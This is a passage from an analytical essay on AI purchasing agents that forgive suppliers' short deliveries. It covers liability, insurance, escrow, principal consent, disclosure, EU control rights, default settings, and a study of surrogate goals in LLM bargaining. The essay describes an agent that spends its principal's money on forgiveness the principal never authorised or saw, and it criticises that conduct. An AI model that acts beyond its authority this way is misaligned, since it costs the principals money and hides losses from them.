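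The café log would show at once whether the agent had ever told anyone about the shortfalls, but Yao's method is otherwise less suited to forgiveness. Yao asks courts to find the point at which the agent departed from what the user had authorised. There is an obvious one in Davos, but not in the café case, where the agent was patient from the start and treated the tenth short delivery exactly as it had treated the first. The best evidence about that patience is therefore in the developer's training and testing records and the deployer's instructions, which the cafés don't have. A court that relied mainly on the log might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

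### Who could have avoided the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that, other things being equal, a loss should fall on the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost, known as the "cheapest cost avoider." This test applies whether or not software resembles an employee. He and Jon Hirschoff later refined it to assign the loss to the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result.

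The coffee supplier could have avoided the loss at almost no cost by delivering 500 kilos, so it should pay first. A deployer that compensates the cafés should take over their claim against the supplier. The test matters when the supplier can't or won't pay.

Suppose the deployer has 1,000 customers and never told them how readily the agent forgives shortfalls. Adding a limit on forgiven shortfalls and a weekly report costs the deployer €50,000, or €50 per customer. If each customer instead paid someone €30 an hour to spend ten minutes a week comparing delivery notes with invoices, that would cost each of them €260 a year, and few would know they needed to. The deployer can prevent the loss more cheaply, so it should pay. It might fairly leave the first €360 with the cafés, since most purchasing managers would have let one shortfall pass, and owe them the other €3,240. If the developer had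 concealed the model's tendency to forgive from the deployer, the developer should bear the loss instead.

**A disclosed default.** Suppose the deployer had told the cafés plainly that the agent forgives any shortfall below 10% and reports each one, and had given them an easy way to change this. The cafés know how far they trust their roaster and how much a quarrel with it would hurt them, so they are better placed to choose and should normally bear the €3,600. But if the deployer could see by the fourth week that the same roaster was sending short deliveries to forty other customers, a single warning would have prevented the remaining six losses, and the deployer should bear those €2,160.

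Finally, suppose the cafés had raised the limit from two forgiven shortfalls to five because they couldn't afford to lose the roaster. They should bear the first five losses, which total €1,800. If the deployer had to reimburse them, the cafés could benefit from patience at its expense, and every customer would choose the highest setting. The deployer should bear the other €1,800 because its agent exceeded the limit. If a regulator had imposed the higher limit, public compensation would be worth considering, because neither company would have chosen that limit.

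Under contracts like those described above, the cafés would bear most or all of the loss in each of these cases. Companies are free to agree on other terms, and a customer who wants protection can pay for it. That justifies the outcome only if the agent's forgiving default is disclosed, because the cafés can't bargain over a risk they don't know exists.

### Liability and needless suspicion

If a company has to pay whenever its agent forgives someone who cheated, it will build an agent that forgives nobody. The earlier example of a test with 1,000 deliveries shows how much such an agent could harm principals.

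| Agent | Developer pays if liable for all forgiven cheating | Total loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Forgives everything | €18,000 | €18,000 |
| Forgives nothing | €0 | €75,000 |
| Asks for evidence first | €3,600 | €11,100 |

A developer that considered only its own liability would choose the agent that forgives nothing, even though that agent causes by far the largest total loss. Customers would complain about the quarrels and some would leave, so the market would correct part of the mistake. But a firm that loses a good supplier may never find out that the agent's accusation was false.

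Making the developer liable for needless quarrels as well would lead it to choose the agent that asks for evidence, because it would then bear the total in the right-hand column. But the cafés would have to prove that a disputed shortfall was an accident, and the original problem arose because nobody could tell whether shortfalls were accidental.

Limiting liability to undisclosed or excessive forgiveness is more practical. Suppose the deployer states that the agent asks for evidence after every shortfall and forgives at most two unexplained shortfalls per supplier. As long as the agent follows this policy, the deployer owes nothing for the cheating it forgives, so the deployer gains nothing by making the agent harsher. The deployer pays only if the agent forgives a third unexplained shortfall, and for any it forgives after that.

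The rule needs a standard for "excessive" forgiveness that doesn't depend only on what the deployer discloses. Otherwise, a deployer could avoid liability by announcing that its agent forgives everything. One natural standard is the forgiveness rate at which cheating becomes profitable. That rate is hard to calculate for any single supplier, so a court would probably ask instead whether the deployer had tested the agent against suppliers that adapt to it. Disclosure also has to be specific. A customer who reads that "the agent may sometimes show flexibility" can't tell how it will respond to a third short delivery.

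Even a well-drafted rule would leave companies somewhat too cautious, because they tend to stay well away from a limit when they aren't sure where a judge will set it. That uncertainty is a reason to state the limit as a number.

### Insurance and escrow

Some losses remain even when every company has behaved sensibly, and the principals can share them. Suppose 5% of 1,000 café chains each lose €3,600 to a cheat in a given year. The average loss is €180 per chain, so an insurer could cover them all for perhaps €240 each, including its costs. A chain that would struggle to absorb a €3,600 loss might be glad to pay this, though a large one would do better to bear the loss itself.

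Escrow prevents some of these losses instead of spreading them. The cafés pay the €6,000 to a third party, which releases it when the coffee arrives. If the warehouse scale shows 470 kilos, the supplier gets €5,640 and the cafés get €360 back. Nobody has to decide whether the supplier lied. But the supplier waits longer for its money, and someone has to run the scale.

Escrow works only if the payment is released on evidence that the purchasing agent can't waive. If the agent's own confirmation of receipt is enough, a forgiving agent will confirm 500 kilos even after hearing about the torn pallet. A settlement standard for agents could combine the two methods, holding the payment in escrow until the evidence arrives and including insurance for losses that a scale can't detect, such as poor-quality coffee.

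Insurance brings moral hazard, meaning that people take less care once someone else bears the loss. The cafés have less reason to read the agent's reports, and the deployer has less reason to limit the agent's patience. A dishonest café owner could arrange short deliveries with the supplier and split the insurance money. The usual remedy is to leave part of the loss with the insured. If the cafés bore 20% of the €3,600 loss, they would lose €720. The insurer could also require them to report a shortfall within a week and refuse to cover losses from any supplier after its second unexplained shortfall.

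Such terms don't apply to the suppliers. If insurance lets an agent keep its forgiveness rate above the level at which cheating pays, more suppliers will cheat. If the share of chains that suffer a loss rose from 5% to 20%, the average loss would rise from €180 to €720, three times the premium. The insurer therefore has to consider the forgiveness rate itself, and might charge less to insure an agent with a lower rate.

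Pooling also works best when losses occur at different times, and a shared model makes this unlikely. An excuse that fools one copy of the agent will probably fool the others, and dishonest suppliers can pass it on. If all 1,000 chains lost €3,600 in the same year, the insurer would owe €3.6 million, or fifteen years of premiums. It could cap its total payout for any one model, but that would leave the cafés without full cover just when a trick had spread. Testing each new version against adaptive suppliers before insuring it would at least catch the tricks a tester can think of.

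## Obtaining the principal's consent

Insurance and liability rules determine who pays for a loss, but not whether anyone was entitled to be generous with the money. If the owner of the café chain overlooks ten short deliveries because she likes her roaster, people may call her admirable or foolish, but the €3,600 is hers to give away. A developer that builds the same patience into her agent needs her authority, because it is being generous to suppliers with her money.

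### Trustees who give up a debt

In England and Wales, section 15 of the *Trustee Act 1925* lets trustees, who manage money for someone else, settle or abandon a debt owed to the trust. They aren't liable for the resulting loss if they used the skill and care that was reasonable given their knowledge and experience.

The Charity Commission's *Trustees' power to compromise* explains that charity trustees may accept less than the charity could claim only if there is real doubt about whether the claim would succeed, or if pursuing it would be prohibitively expensive. Trustees should also consider whether the other side can pay. If they can enforce a claim without difficulty, they ought not to settle for less.

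By this standard, a trustee running the cafés could write off €360 if recovering it meant a dispute costing €1,500, but not if she could deduct it from the next invoice. After ten short deliveries that the supplier has admitted, she would find it very hard to justify her patience.

Charity trustees with a personal interest in a claim can't settle it without the Commission's approval. A developer has this kind of interest, because a patient model spares it complaints and embarrassment. The developer may be right that patience serves the cafés, but it isn't a neutral judge.

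Charities can sometimes waive their right to money purely out of moral duty, even when this doesn't serve the charity. The Charity Commission's *How charities can make a moral, or 'ex gratia', payment (CC7)* still requires them to make sure that whoever decides has the authority to do so.

### Forgiving a wrong and declining to retaliate

Many philosophers hold that only the victim of a wrong has standing to forgive it. By standing they usually mean the ability to forgive at all, rather than the right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* compares this to a debt, which only the creditor can cancel. Pettigrove (2009) argues that other people can meaningfully forgive too. *In Defense of Third-Party Forgiveness* (2017) agrees, but requires that they have a suitable relation to the victim or the wrongdoer and engage empathetically. A developer that set the model's patience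 a year before the first short delivery hardly meets those conditions.

The cafés' agent looks more like a proxy, who forgives on the victim's behalf. Critics of proxy forgiveness ask how the proxy can know what the victim would have wanted, and what happens when several people claim to speak for the victim and disagree. Both problems arise here because the developer, the deployer and the cafés' manager may each want a different level of patience from the agent.

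But a purchasing agent only has to cooperate again. It doesn't need to forgive in the philosophers' sense, which usually involves giving up resentment or releasing the wrongdoer from an obligation. A café that keeps buying from a roaster it no longer trusts, because nobody else delivers on Mondays, is cooperating without forgiving. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry classes putting up with a wrong in this way as condoning it.

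Most philosophers also think that people can forgive only past and present wrongs. A manager who lets the agent overlook two shortfalls next year is therefore making an ordinary business decision rather than forgiving anyone in advance. She is deciding how much money to risk on keeping her suppliers, and she can delegate that decision.

| What the agent does after a short delivery | What the cafés give up | Authority the agent needs |
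|---|---|---|
| Asks for a credit and reorders without accusing anyone | Very little | General authority to buy coffee |
| Pays in full but reserves the claim | €360 for now, perhaps for good | A limit on the shortfalls it may overlook |
| Releases the claim | €360 for certain | An explicit power to give up claims |
| Tells the supplier that the cafés forgive it | Their grievance | The cafés' own decision, which the agent only passes on |

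### Terms, informed choice and the reasonable principal

A deployer that has to show it had its customers' authority can cite the terms they accepted, a choice they made specifically about forgiveness, or what a reasonable customer would have agreed to.

General terms are the weakest basis for claiming consent. They usually make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does, so a customer who clicks "accept" has agreed to bear the loss, but not to the policy that caused it if the terms don't describe that policy. PYMNTS gives a similar example of a traveller who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The traveller has approved a budget, but the agent can accept a nonrefundable fare or add insurance without asking again. Similarly, a weekly budget of €6,000 for 500 kilos of coffee doesn't authorise the agent to pay €6,000 for 470 kilos.

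Staying with an agent is a sign of consent to its conduct only if customers can see their losses. In Anthropic's employee market, people with the weaker model didn't notice that they had done worse, so customers' freedom to leave may not show that those who stay have consented.

A choice about forgiveness itself is much better evidence of consent. Suppose the cafés read that the agent will overlook two shortfalls per supplier, and they agree. Unnoticed losses weaken this consent too, because cafés that can't see by June what forgiveness has cost them have no occasion to withdraw what they agreed to in January. An informed choice therefore needs regular reports on losses as well as a good explanation at the start. It also takes attention, and an owner who faces forty such choices before her first order will probably click through them as she would through general terms.

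Claiming that a reasonable principal would agree doesn't require consulting the cafés, which makes the claim convenient and easy to abuse. It works when nearly all principals would want the same thing, as with a single torn pallet, but fails when their circumstances differ, because two equally reasonable café chains could give opposite answers. For example, suppose that 10% of suppliers always cheat and that the agent forgives a third of shortfalls, as before. If a quarrel costs €1,500, forgiving gains the principal an average of €15 a week per supplier, but if a quarrel costs only €500, forgiving loses €3 a week.

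This claim doesn't depend on whether customers notice their losses. But customers who don't notice won't complain, so a deployer that guessed wrong about what they would allow may not find out. It can check by showing 100 randomly chosen customers everything their agents forgave last year, with the amounts and the excuses, and asking whether they would have allowed it. If 95 say yes, the deployer can fairly presume that the others would too, but if only 60 do, it has to ask each customer.

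The presumption is reasonable for one small shortfall with a plausible excuse. Repeated or larger losses need an actual choice.

### A sample disclosure

To make that choice, the cafés need to know what the agent will overlook, the largest loss this allows, who gains from it, and how they will hear about losses. For a chain with eight suppliers, the deployer might write something like this (the figures are invented):

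> If a delivery is up to 10% short and the supplier gives a plausible reason, your agent will pay the invoice in full and order again, at most twice a year for each supplier. For any larger or later shortfall, it will ask the supplier for a credit before it pays. On a €6,000 order, this can cost you €600 at a time and €1,200 a year per supplier. Across all suppliers, the agent will overlook at most €3,000 a year without asking you. These figures don't include the cost of replacing missing goods at short notice. The supplier keeps the money unless you claim it back. We gain too, because disputes take up our staff's time, but no supplier pays us a commission. We will email you the amount and the supplier's explanation on the day the agent overlooks a shortfall, and send you a total every month. The agent cannot give up your claim, and it will tell the supplier in writing that you keep it.

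The annual ceiling matters most. Without it, the eight suppliers could cost the chain €9,600 a year, and a cheat that reopened under a new name would get two more chances. The cafés would learn much less from a forgiveness rate. If the agent forgave one shortfall in three, which sounds cautious, a supplier that delivered €360 short in each of 50 weeks would take €6,000 on average, and an unlucky buyer could lose more. The average loss among other customers could also mislead the cafés, because it would mostly reflect honest suppliers.

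The deployer should send the disclosure to the cafés but keep it from their suppliers, because a supplier that knows the limits can short every buyer that uses the agent by 10% twice. The cafés can rely on the ceiling even if the rules leak.

Common wording would make such disclosures easier to read and compare. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) proposes a shared library of standard terms for agents' transactions. It would be modelled on Creative Commons licences, with terms that both people and agents can understand. Such a library could include a few standard levels of forgiveness, each with its own method of calculating the largest possible loss.

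### Recording what the person approved

A clear disclosure is little help a year later if nobody can show which version the cafés approved. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard from 2026, addresses a closely related problem, proving the terms of a deal. It turns the exact text into a digital fingerprint, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the text, and links it to the payment. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, either side can then prove which terms applied without trusting the other's records.

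The principal gives consent through the buyer's policy. The Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* suggests that principals set spending caps and specify when a person must approve a deal. In the example in the protocol's *Appendix A*, a purchasing agent may sign alone for commitments below $10,000. When a seller asks for an annual commitment of $25,000, the agent stops, and a person reviews and approves the terms. The company keeps the signed acceptance and the policy in force at the time, so it has a record of what the person approved and what the agent was allowed to sign alone.

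PYMNTS reports that the protocol halts large or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, but the American Arbitration Association describes it as an audit trail that doesn't block deals. The halt comes from the buyer's policy, which the protocol recommends but doesn't require, so purchases for a café that never wrote a policy wouldn't be halted.

The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* treats a signature that complies with the policy as within the agent's actual authority. It also acknowledges that no binding court decision has settled whether an agent accepts a seller's posted terms on its principal's behalf when it buys without human review. A signature can also prove that the manager approved a document without proving that she understood it.

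None of these checks would have stopped the coffee supplier. They apply when an agent commits to a deal, but the agent forgives shortfalls later, when the goods arrive. €360 is also far below any sensible threshold for human approval. The cafés would need a record that continues after signing.

| Decision | Who made it | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| To buy 500 kilos a week | The manager | Contract, signature and date |
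| To overlook up to two shortfalls per supplier | The manager | The disclosure she saw and the limits she approved |
| To believe the story about the torn pallet | The agent, within its limits | Weight, excuse, and any evidence it asked for |
| To pay in full for a third shortfall | The agent, outside its limits | The same, and an immediate alert to the manager |

The deployer could also change the agent's instructions after the manager consents. A draft protocol published through the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, would help reveal this. Before the agent acts, the user signs a receipt that sets the scope and duration of the agent's authority and includes a fingerprint of the deployer's instructions. If the deployer then told the agent to be more patient, the instructions would no longer match the receipt.

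### When the principal is a firm

A company can consent only through people, and the manager who decides how forgiving its agent should be seldom bears the resulting losses. The owners do, through lower profits. That alone doesn't invalidate her consent, because they hired her to make such decisions. The Charity Commission takes a similar view of charities run as companies. Their directors have wide powers of management, which normally let them settle claims if they take reasonable care.

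A manager whose bonus depends on having few supplier disputes gains from every shortfall the agent overlooks, so someone without that interest should set the limit, as with the conflicted trustee.

Clients may have even less say. Suppose a caterer uses the same agent and passes on 80% of its coffee costs to its clients, but bears the cost of quarrels itself. As in the earlier example, forgiving saves €30 a week with an honest supplier and loses €120 a week to a cheat, but the caterer now pays only €24 of that €120. The caterer therefore gains from forgiving as long as fewer than about 56% of suppliers cheat, although the break-even share is 20% when the clients' losses are counted. If 40% cheat, the caterer gains an average of €8.40 a week per supplier and its clients lose €38.40. The caterer's manager may have made a fully informed choice, but most of the money at risk was the clients'.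 The caterer should either bear the overlooked losses itself or get the clients' agreement in its contracts with them.

Staff can suffer in a less obvious way, by coming under suspicion when their branch keeps finding less coffee in its storeroom than the invoices show. The firm doesn't need their consent to every purchasing policy, but it should send the agent's reports to the branch as well as to head office.

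Charities already have rules for delegated generosity. Trustees can delegate decisions on moral payments but remain responsible for them, and ICAEW's *Empowering trustees* advises that records must clearly show that the decision-maker used the authority correctly. Charities must also disclose these payments, as ICAEW's *Ex gratia payments* explains. A firm could likewise show its owners a yearly total of what its agents forgave. Owners who dislike the figure can replace the manager or sell their shares. Citizens have no equally easy remedy when a state's agent is generous with their taxes.

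### Restraint that protects other people

One could argue that an AI agent doesn't need its principal's consent to refrain from retaliating. If retaliation harms others, the principal has no right to it, so an agent that holds back takes nothing that was hers. Speed limits similarly apply without each driver's consent because they protect other people.

This is a good argument about some kinds of retaliation. An agent shouldn't publicly accuse a roaster of fraud over one torn pallet or flood its office with threats. Either could badly harm an innocent business, so the developer can forbid such conduct without asking the cafés, though the deployer should tell them about the restriction.

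The need to protect others can't justify the agent paying for coffee that never arrived. If the cafés deduct €360 for the 30 missing kilos, even an honest roaster loses only money it hadn't earned, and the deduction doesn't injure anyone the way a speeding car does.

A better version of the argument is that all principals might be better off if every agent held back, because quarrels would do less harm overall. Drivers benefit in the same way when everyone obeys the speed limit. But a speed limit binds every driver and is set by a public authority that drivers can hold to account. A developer binds only the people who use its model, so its customers have to hold back while the cheats they deal with do not.

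Forgiveness can also put others at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related concern that sparing unrepentant wrongdoers from punishment removes a protection for the community as well as the victim. A roaster that has kept €3,600 without consequences has more reason to deliver short to its next customer. Concern for others therefore supports patience while the supplier may well be innocent, but counts against it as evidence of cheating grows. By the tenth short delivery, the agent's patience mainly protects a cheat, and only the cafés could have authorised the agent to spend their money this way.

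## Choosing a default and giving the principal a setting

The cafés can authorise their agent's forgiveness only if they can set how forgiving it is. They need settings for the forgiveness rate *g*, the total loss the agent may forgive any one counterparty, and the point at which it asks the owner instead of deciding itself. Many owners will never open the settings page, so the deployer also has to choose defaults.

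### Capping the loss to one counterparty

A forgiveness rate alone does not limit how much the principal can lose. With the payoffs used earlier, the principal loses one point each time the agent forgives a constant defector, so at *g* = 1/3 the cafés lose about 100 points to a supplier that defects for 300 rounds. If the agent may forgive any supplier at most five times, the loss stops at five points, whatever excuses the supplier invents. After the fifth time, the agent plays plain tit for tat with that supplier.

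Honest suppliers' accidents also use up the cap, so a smaller cap isn't always cheaper. Suppose the agent forgives every shortfall until it reaches a yearly cap, and honest suppliers have accidents in 2% of their 50 deliveries a year.

| Yearly cap per supplier | Loss to a supplier that is always €360 short | Honest suppliers that exceed the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 shortfalls | €720 | 8% |
| 5 shortfalls | €1,800 | 0.05% |

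If each honest supplier that exceeds the cap causes one dispute costing €1,500, the larger cap is cheaper as long as fewer than about 10% of suppliers always cheat. The deployer should set the cap in euros rather than as a number of shortfalls, because a supplier that takes €6,000 and delivers nothing has fallen short only once.

A cheat can get around the cap by coming back under a new name. Twenty names allow it 100 points instead of five. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that organisations admit only registered AI agents, much as they refuse customers whose identity they haven't verified. Each organisation that adopted the rule would put pressure on its counterparties to register too. Registration would stop a supplier from just relabelling its sales agent, but a determined cheat could still set up a new company and register a new agent for it. Registration therefore helps enforce caps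 only if it can be traced back to the people in charge.

The cafés can also have the agent forgive nothing until a supplier has made ten full deliveries. A cheat then has to run an honest business under each new name before it can exploit the cap. However, about 18% of honest newcomers will have an accident within their first ten deliveries, and the agent won't forgive them. A ceiling on forgiven losses across all suppliers avoids this problem, but one cheat with many names can use up the whole allowance and leave none for everyone else.

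### When the agent should ask

A manager who knows the roaster can sometimes settle in a minute what the agent can only guess. Whether it pays to ask her depends on how doubtful the case is. In the earlier example, a new supplier was 34% likely to be a cheat after one short delivery and 96% likely after two. Forgiving a cheat costs €360 and disputing an accident costs €1,500, so the expected losses on a single delivery are:

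| Probability that the supplier is cheating | If the agent forgives | If the agent disputes | Most that a question can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €4 | €1,485 | €4 |
| 34% | €122 | €990 | €122 |
| 81% | €292 | €285 | €285 |
| 96% | €346 | €60 | €60 |

The agent can already pick the smaller loss, so asking the manager saves at most that amount, and only if she knows the answer. Suppose ten minutes of her time costs €5 and she can settle one case in ten. Asking is then worth it when the smaller loss, shown in the last column, exceeds €50. The agent should not ask about a trusted roaster's torn pallet, but it should ask about a newcomer's first shortfall and, above all, when the evidence is almost evenly balanced between the two mistakes.

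These sums leave out the limits of her attention. A manager who gets twenty questions a day will start approving them without reading them, and the saving will disappear. The agent also needs to know what to do while it waits for an answer. It could pay for the 470 kilos that arrived, hold back the disputed €360 and keep the next order in place, so that a slow answer does little harm.

### The European Law Institute's control rights

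In the European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, from December 2023, the institute argues that an assistant's acts should bind a consumer only if she keeps enough control over it. She should be able to:

- approve a contract, or object to it, before it binds her,
- set and review the parameters the assistant uses for its decisions, and
- suspend or disconnect the assistant.

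Twigg-Flesner (2023), in *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law*, presents these as core design requirements that leave the consumer in "ultimate control". The institute prefers letting the consumer object to a purchase over requiring her approval, because an assistant that needs approval for every purchase automates little. It suggests sending a notification to her phone, then giving her a short time to stop the deal. It advises against adding a grace period after the contract is made, since European consumers can already withdraw from many online purchases.

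The final rules of 2025 keep much of this. Article 6 requires suppliers of assistants to offer either confirmation or objection, or to let consumers opt out entirely, as the European Law Institute explains. Article 15 also requires suppliers who learn of problematic trading partners to warn users.

A forgiveness rate that the deployer has set in advance is a parameter in the institute's sense, so the deployer should disclose it and let the consumer change it. The right to object fits less well, because it applies before a contract is made and the agent forgives after delivery. It can still help with the next order. When the assistant is about to buy a table from the shop that owes the woman a chair, the notification could mention the chair and give her an hour to stop the purchase. Disconnecting the assistant prevents further losses but does not recover earlier ones.

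A legal duty to ask at the moment of purchase may exist anyway. Busch points out in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that EU law requires consumers to explicitly acknowledge a payment obligation, and assumes that a human is making the decision. Such a duty would require an assistant to ask before buying six chairs, but not to report that only five arrived.

All these rules concern consumers, so the café chain would have to get similar controls by contract. The European Law Institute's project with UNCITRAL, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, is meant to produce standard terms for businesses as well as consumers. It runs until March 2027.

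### What people choose, and whether they choose at all

Evidence from retirement savings suggests that most principals will keep whatever setting they are given. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Of those hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. Many also kept the company's default contribution rate and fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. A default level of forgiveness might persist even longer, because employees can see their contributions on their payslips, while a café owner may never notice that 30 kilos are missing.

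People who do choose may instruct an agent to behave differently from how they would behave themselves. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), groups of six played a game in which each member started with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, members could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it. Some participants played for themselves. Others either picked one of five ready-made agents or configured their own, and then could only watch it play.

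Groups reached the target in 8 of 12 cases when people played themselves, 13 of 15 when they picked agents to play for them, and 7 of 8 when they configured the agents. Domingos and colleagues suggest that choosing in advance makes people think about the final outcome and reduces their fear of betrayal. But the samples were small and the participants were mostly students. If delegation had no effect, a gap this large in its favour would still appear by chance about one time in six.

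One of the ready-made agents resembled a forgiving one. It contributed only when the other five had together put in 10 units or less in the previous round, so it made up for their shortfalls. This agent and one that always contributed 2 were among the most popular. Fewer people chose an agent that contributed only when the others had put in at least 10, which is closer to tit for tat.

This is weak evidence that café owners would choose patience. In the game, players who make up for someone else's shortfall help to save their own money, while the cafés gain nothing by paying for a cheat's missing coffee. Domingos and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on negotiation and trading, which are closer to buying coffee than the game is. In those experiments, people designed agents that were less fair and cooperative than people usually are face to face.

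Most participants who delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time, although the groups with agents had done better. Those who had configured their agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one. It may therefore be worth offering principals a setting to increase their trust, even if they choose something close to the default.

### When every principal chooses freely

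A principal's best setting also depends on what other principals choose, because only one side has to forgive to end a quarrel between honest parties. Suppose many agents are paired at random and interact over many rounds, with rare errors. A fixed 30% of the agents always defect, and the principals of the rest choose between forgiving at *g* = 1/3 and plain tit for tat. As calculated earlier, two honest agents average 3 a round if either forgives and 2.25 if neither does. Against a constant defector, a forgiving agent averages 2/3 a round and an unforgiving one averages 1.

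A forgiving principal therefore gets 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 2.3, whatever the other honest principals choose. If a share *x* of the honest principals forgive, an unforgiving one gets

0.7 × [3*x* + 2.25(1 − *x*)] + 0.3 × 1 = 1.875 + 0.525*x*.

That is 2.4 if all the others forgive and 1.875 if none do. A principal benefits from being strict when many others forgive, because the other side then ends the quarrels while the strict principal loses less to cheats.

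Forgiving and strict principals do equally well when 1.875 + 0.525*x* = 2.3, which gives *x* ≈ 0.81. If more than 81% forgive, some can gain by becoming strict, and if fewer do, some can gain by forgiving. If principals choose freely, about 81% therefore end up forgiving, and every honest principal gets 2.3. They would also get 2.3 if a compulsory minimum made all of them forgive.

The same calculation for other shares of constant defectors gives:

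| Always defect | Honest principals that forgive | Average for every honest principal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 2.77 |
| 30% | 81% | 2.30 |
| 50% | 56% | 1.83 |
| 70% | None | 1.38 |

The weakest assumption is that the share of defectors stays fixed. A forgiveness rate above the safe limit of 1/3 would create new defectors. Setting the rate just below that limit changes little. At *g* = 0.3, about 83% forgive and everyone honest averages 2.31.

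The result also depends on random matching. If cheats can recognise patient agents, forgiving principals will meet more than their share of cheats. Suppose cheats make up 40% of a forgiving principal's counterparties but still 30% of a strict one's. Forgiving then earns only 2.07, and the share of honest principals who choose it falls from 81% to about 37%. Whether free choice produces a mostly forgiving market depends heavily on how well suppliers can read each other's settings.

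### Surrogate goals

All of these settings trade losses to cheats against losses from quarrels. One form of restraint, the surrogate goal, may avoid this trade-off when the agent faces threats. It is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that threats target something harmless instead of something the principal values. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of a rival that tells a business to leave the local market or face $100 worth of negative advertising. The owner makes the agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success.

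Suppose a rival demands €1,000 from the cafés and threatens to run advertisements that would cost the rival €500 and do €5,000 of damage to the cafés. The agent gives in 40% of the time, and the rival always carries out its threat when the agent refuses.

| | Rival threatens to advertise | Rival threatens to burn €500 |
|---|---|---|
| Cafés' expected loss | €3,400 | €400 |
| Rival's expected gain | €100 | €100 |

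The agent gives in equally often in both columns, so its bargaining position is the same. The rival loses nothing by switching to the harmless threat, and the cafés are no longer harmed when their agent refuses. But an agent that committed to never giving in would leave the rival worse off, and the rival might respond with a commitment of its own. With a surrogate goal, the principal also doesn't have to judge how strong its position is, which it would have to do if it offered the rival money to go away.

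The rival has to believe that the agent really cares about burnt money, and even then it may stick with advertisements because it gains nothing by switching. The principal could encourage the switch by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this would change how the agent deals with rivals who have never heard of surrogate goals. The two threats must also cost the rival the same. Burning money is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, while spreading false rumours may, so a surrogate goal can make threats cheaper and therefore more common.

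A surrogate goal spares the principal the usual losses from restraint when the other side causes harm only to apply pressure. The principal still pays for concessions, €400 in this example, but no more than before. A surrogate goal doesn't help the cafés against their coffee supplier, because the supplier isn't threatening anyone. The supplier wants the €360 and would get it even from an agent that cared about burnt money.

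Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. Each scenario contained an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas. They ran each scenario 20 times to see how often a model gave in. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old.

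The simplest method was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it on 69 of the scenarios and testing it on the other 32. A third method split the task into three calls to the model: one checked whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, another rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and the last responded to the rewritten version. The last call leaves out any mention of burnt money, so the model can't refuse to give in merely because the original threat was harmless. A fourth method added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

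Fine-tuning matched the models' usual responses best, the three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. Oesterheld and colleagues then checked 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody had made a threat, where a surrogate goal should change nothing.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model |
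| Simple prompt, model reasons first | Slightly over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Simple prompt, no reasoning | Over 10% |

The three-step method did best overall, but GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to adjust the prompts to make the comparison meaningful. A principal should therefore check that its agent responds sensibly to ordinary threats before trying to preserve those responses.

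In these tests, a model could only give in or refuse, and no rival chose between the two threats. The tests show that a model can treat burnt money like real damage, but not that an actual rival would believe this and switch threats.

### A forgiving default with adjustable limits

Principals need a setting because the money is theirs and their stakes differ. No single default suits both a café chain whose quarrels cost €1,500 and one whose quarrels cost €500, and only the chains know whether they have a spare roaster.

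A fixed default has the advantage of working for principals who aren't paying attention. In the model with 30% constant defectors, suppose nine in ten honest principals never touch the setting. If the default is forgiving and the attentive tenth choose strictness, the inattentive get 2.3 a round and the attentive 2.35. If the default is strict and the attentive tenth choose forgiveness, the inattentive get only 1.93. So a deployer who has to guess is much safer choosing a forgiving default in such a market, provided the rate stays below the limit. In a market of short dealings or frequent cheats, the earlier calculations support a stricter default.

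Adjustable rates also let exploiters search for the owners who chose the most forgiving settings and concentrate on them, whereas a fixed rate below the limit gives exploiters nothing to search for. Suppose one buyer in ten has set *g* to 0.9 and the rest have kept 1/3. A supplier sends every buyer three short deliveries and goes on cheating only those whose agents forgave all three. It keeps 73% of the generous buyers but less than 4% of the others, so about 69% of its remaining targets are generous.

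This is a good reason to restrict the setting, but a poor one for removing it. An owner who wants to be generous usually has somebody in mind, such as a roaster she has bought from for ten years. She can raise the rate for that roaster by name while strangers still meet the default. A supplier that probes thousands of buyers then learns little it can use. The controls could look like this:

| Control | Default | What the principal can change |
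|---|---|---|
| Forgiveness rate | Somewhat below the safe limit | Lower for anyone, higher only for named suppliers |
| Cap per supplier | Enough for a few ordinary accidents a year, less for newcomers | Any amount the principal can afford to lose |
| Question to the principal | When the evidence is doubtful or the agent reaches the cap | How often it asks, and whom |

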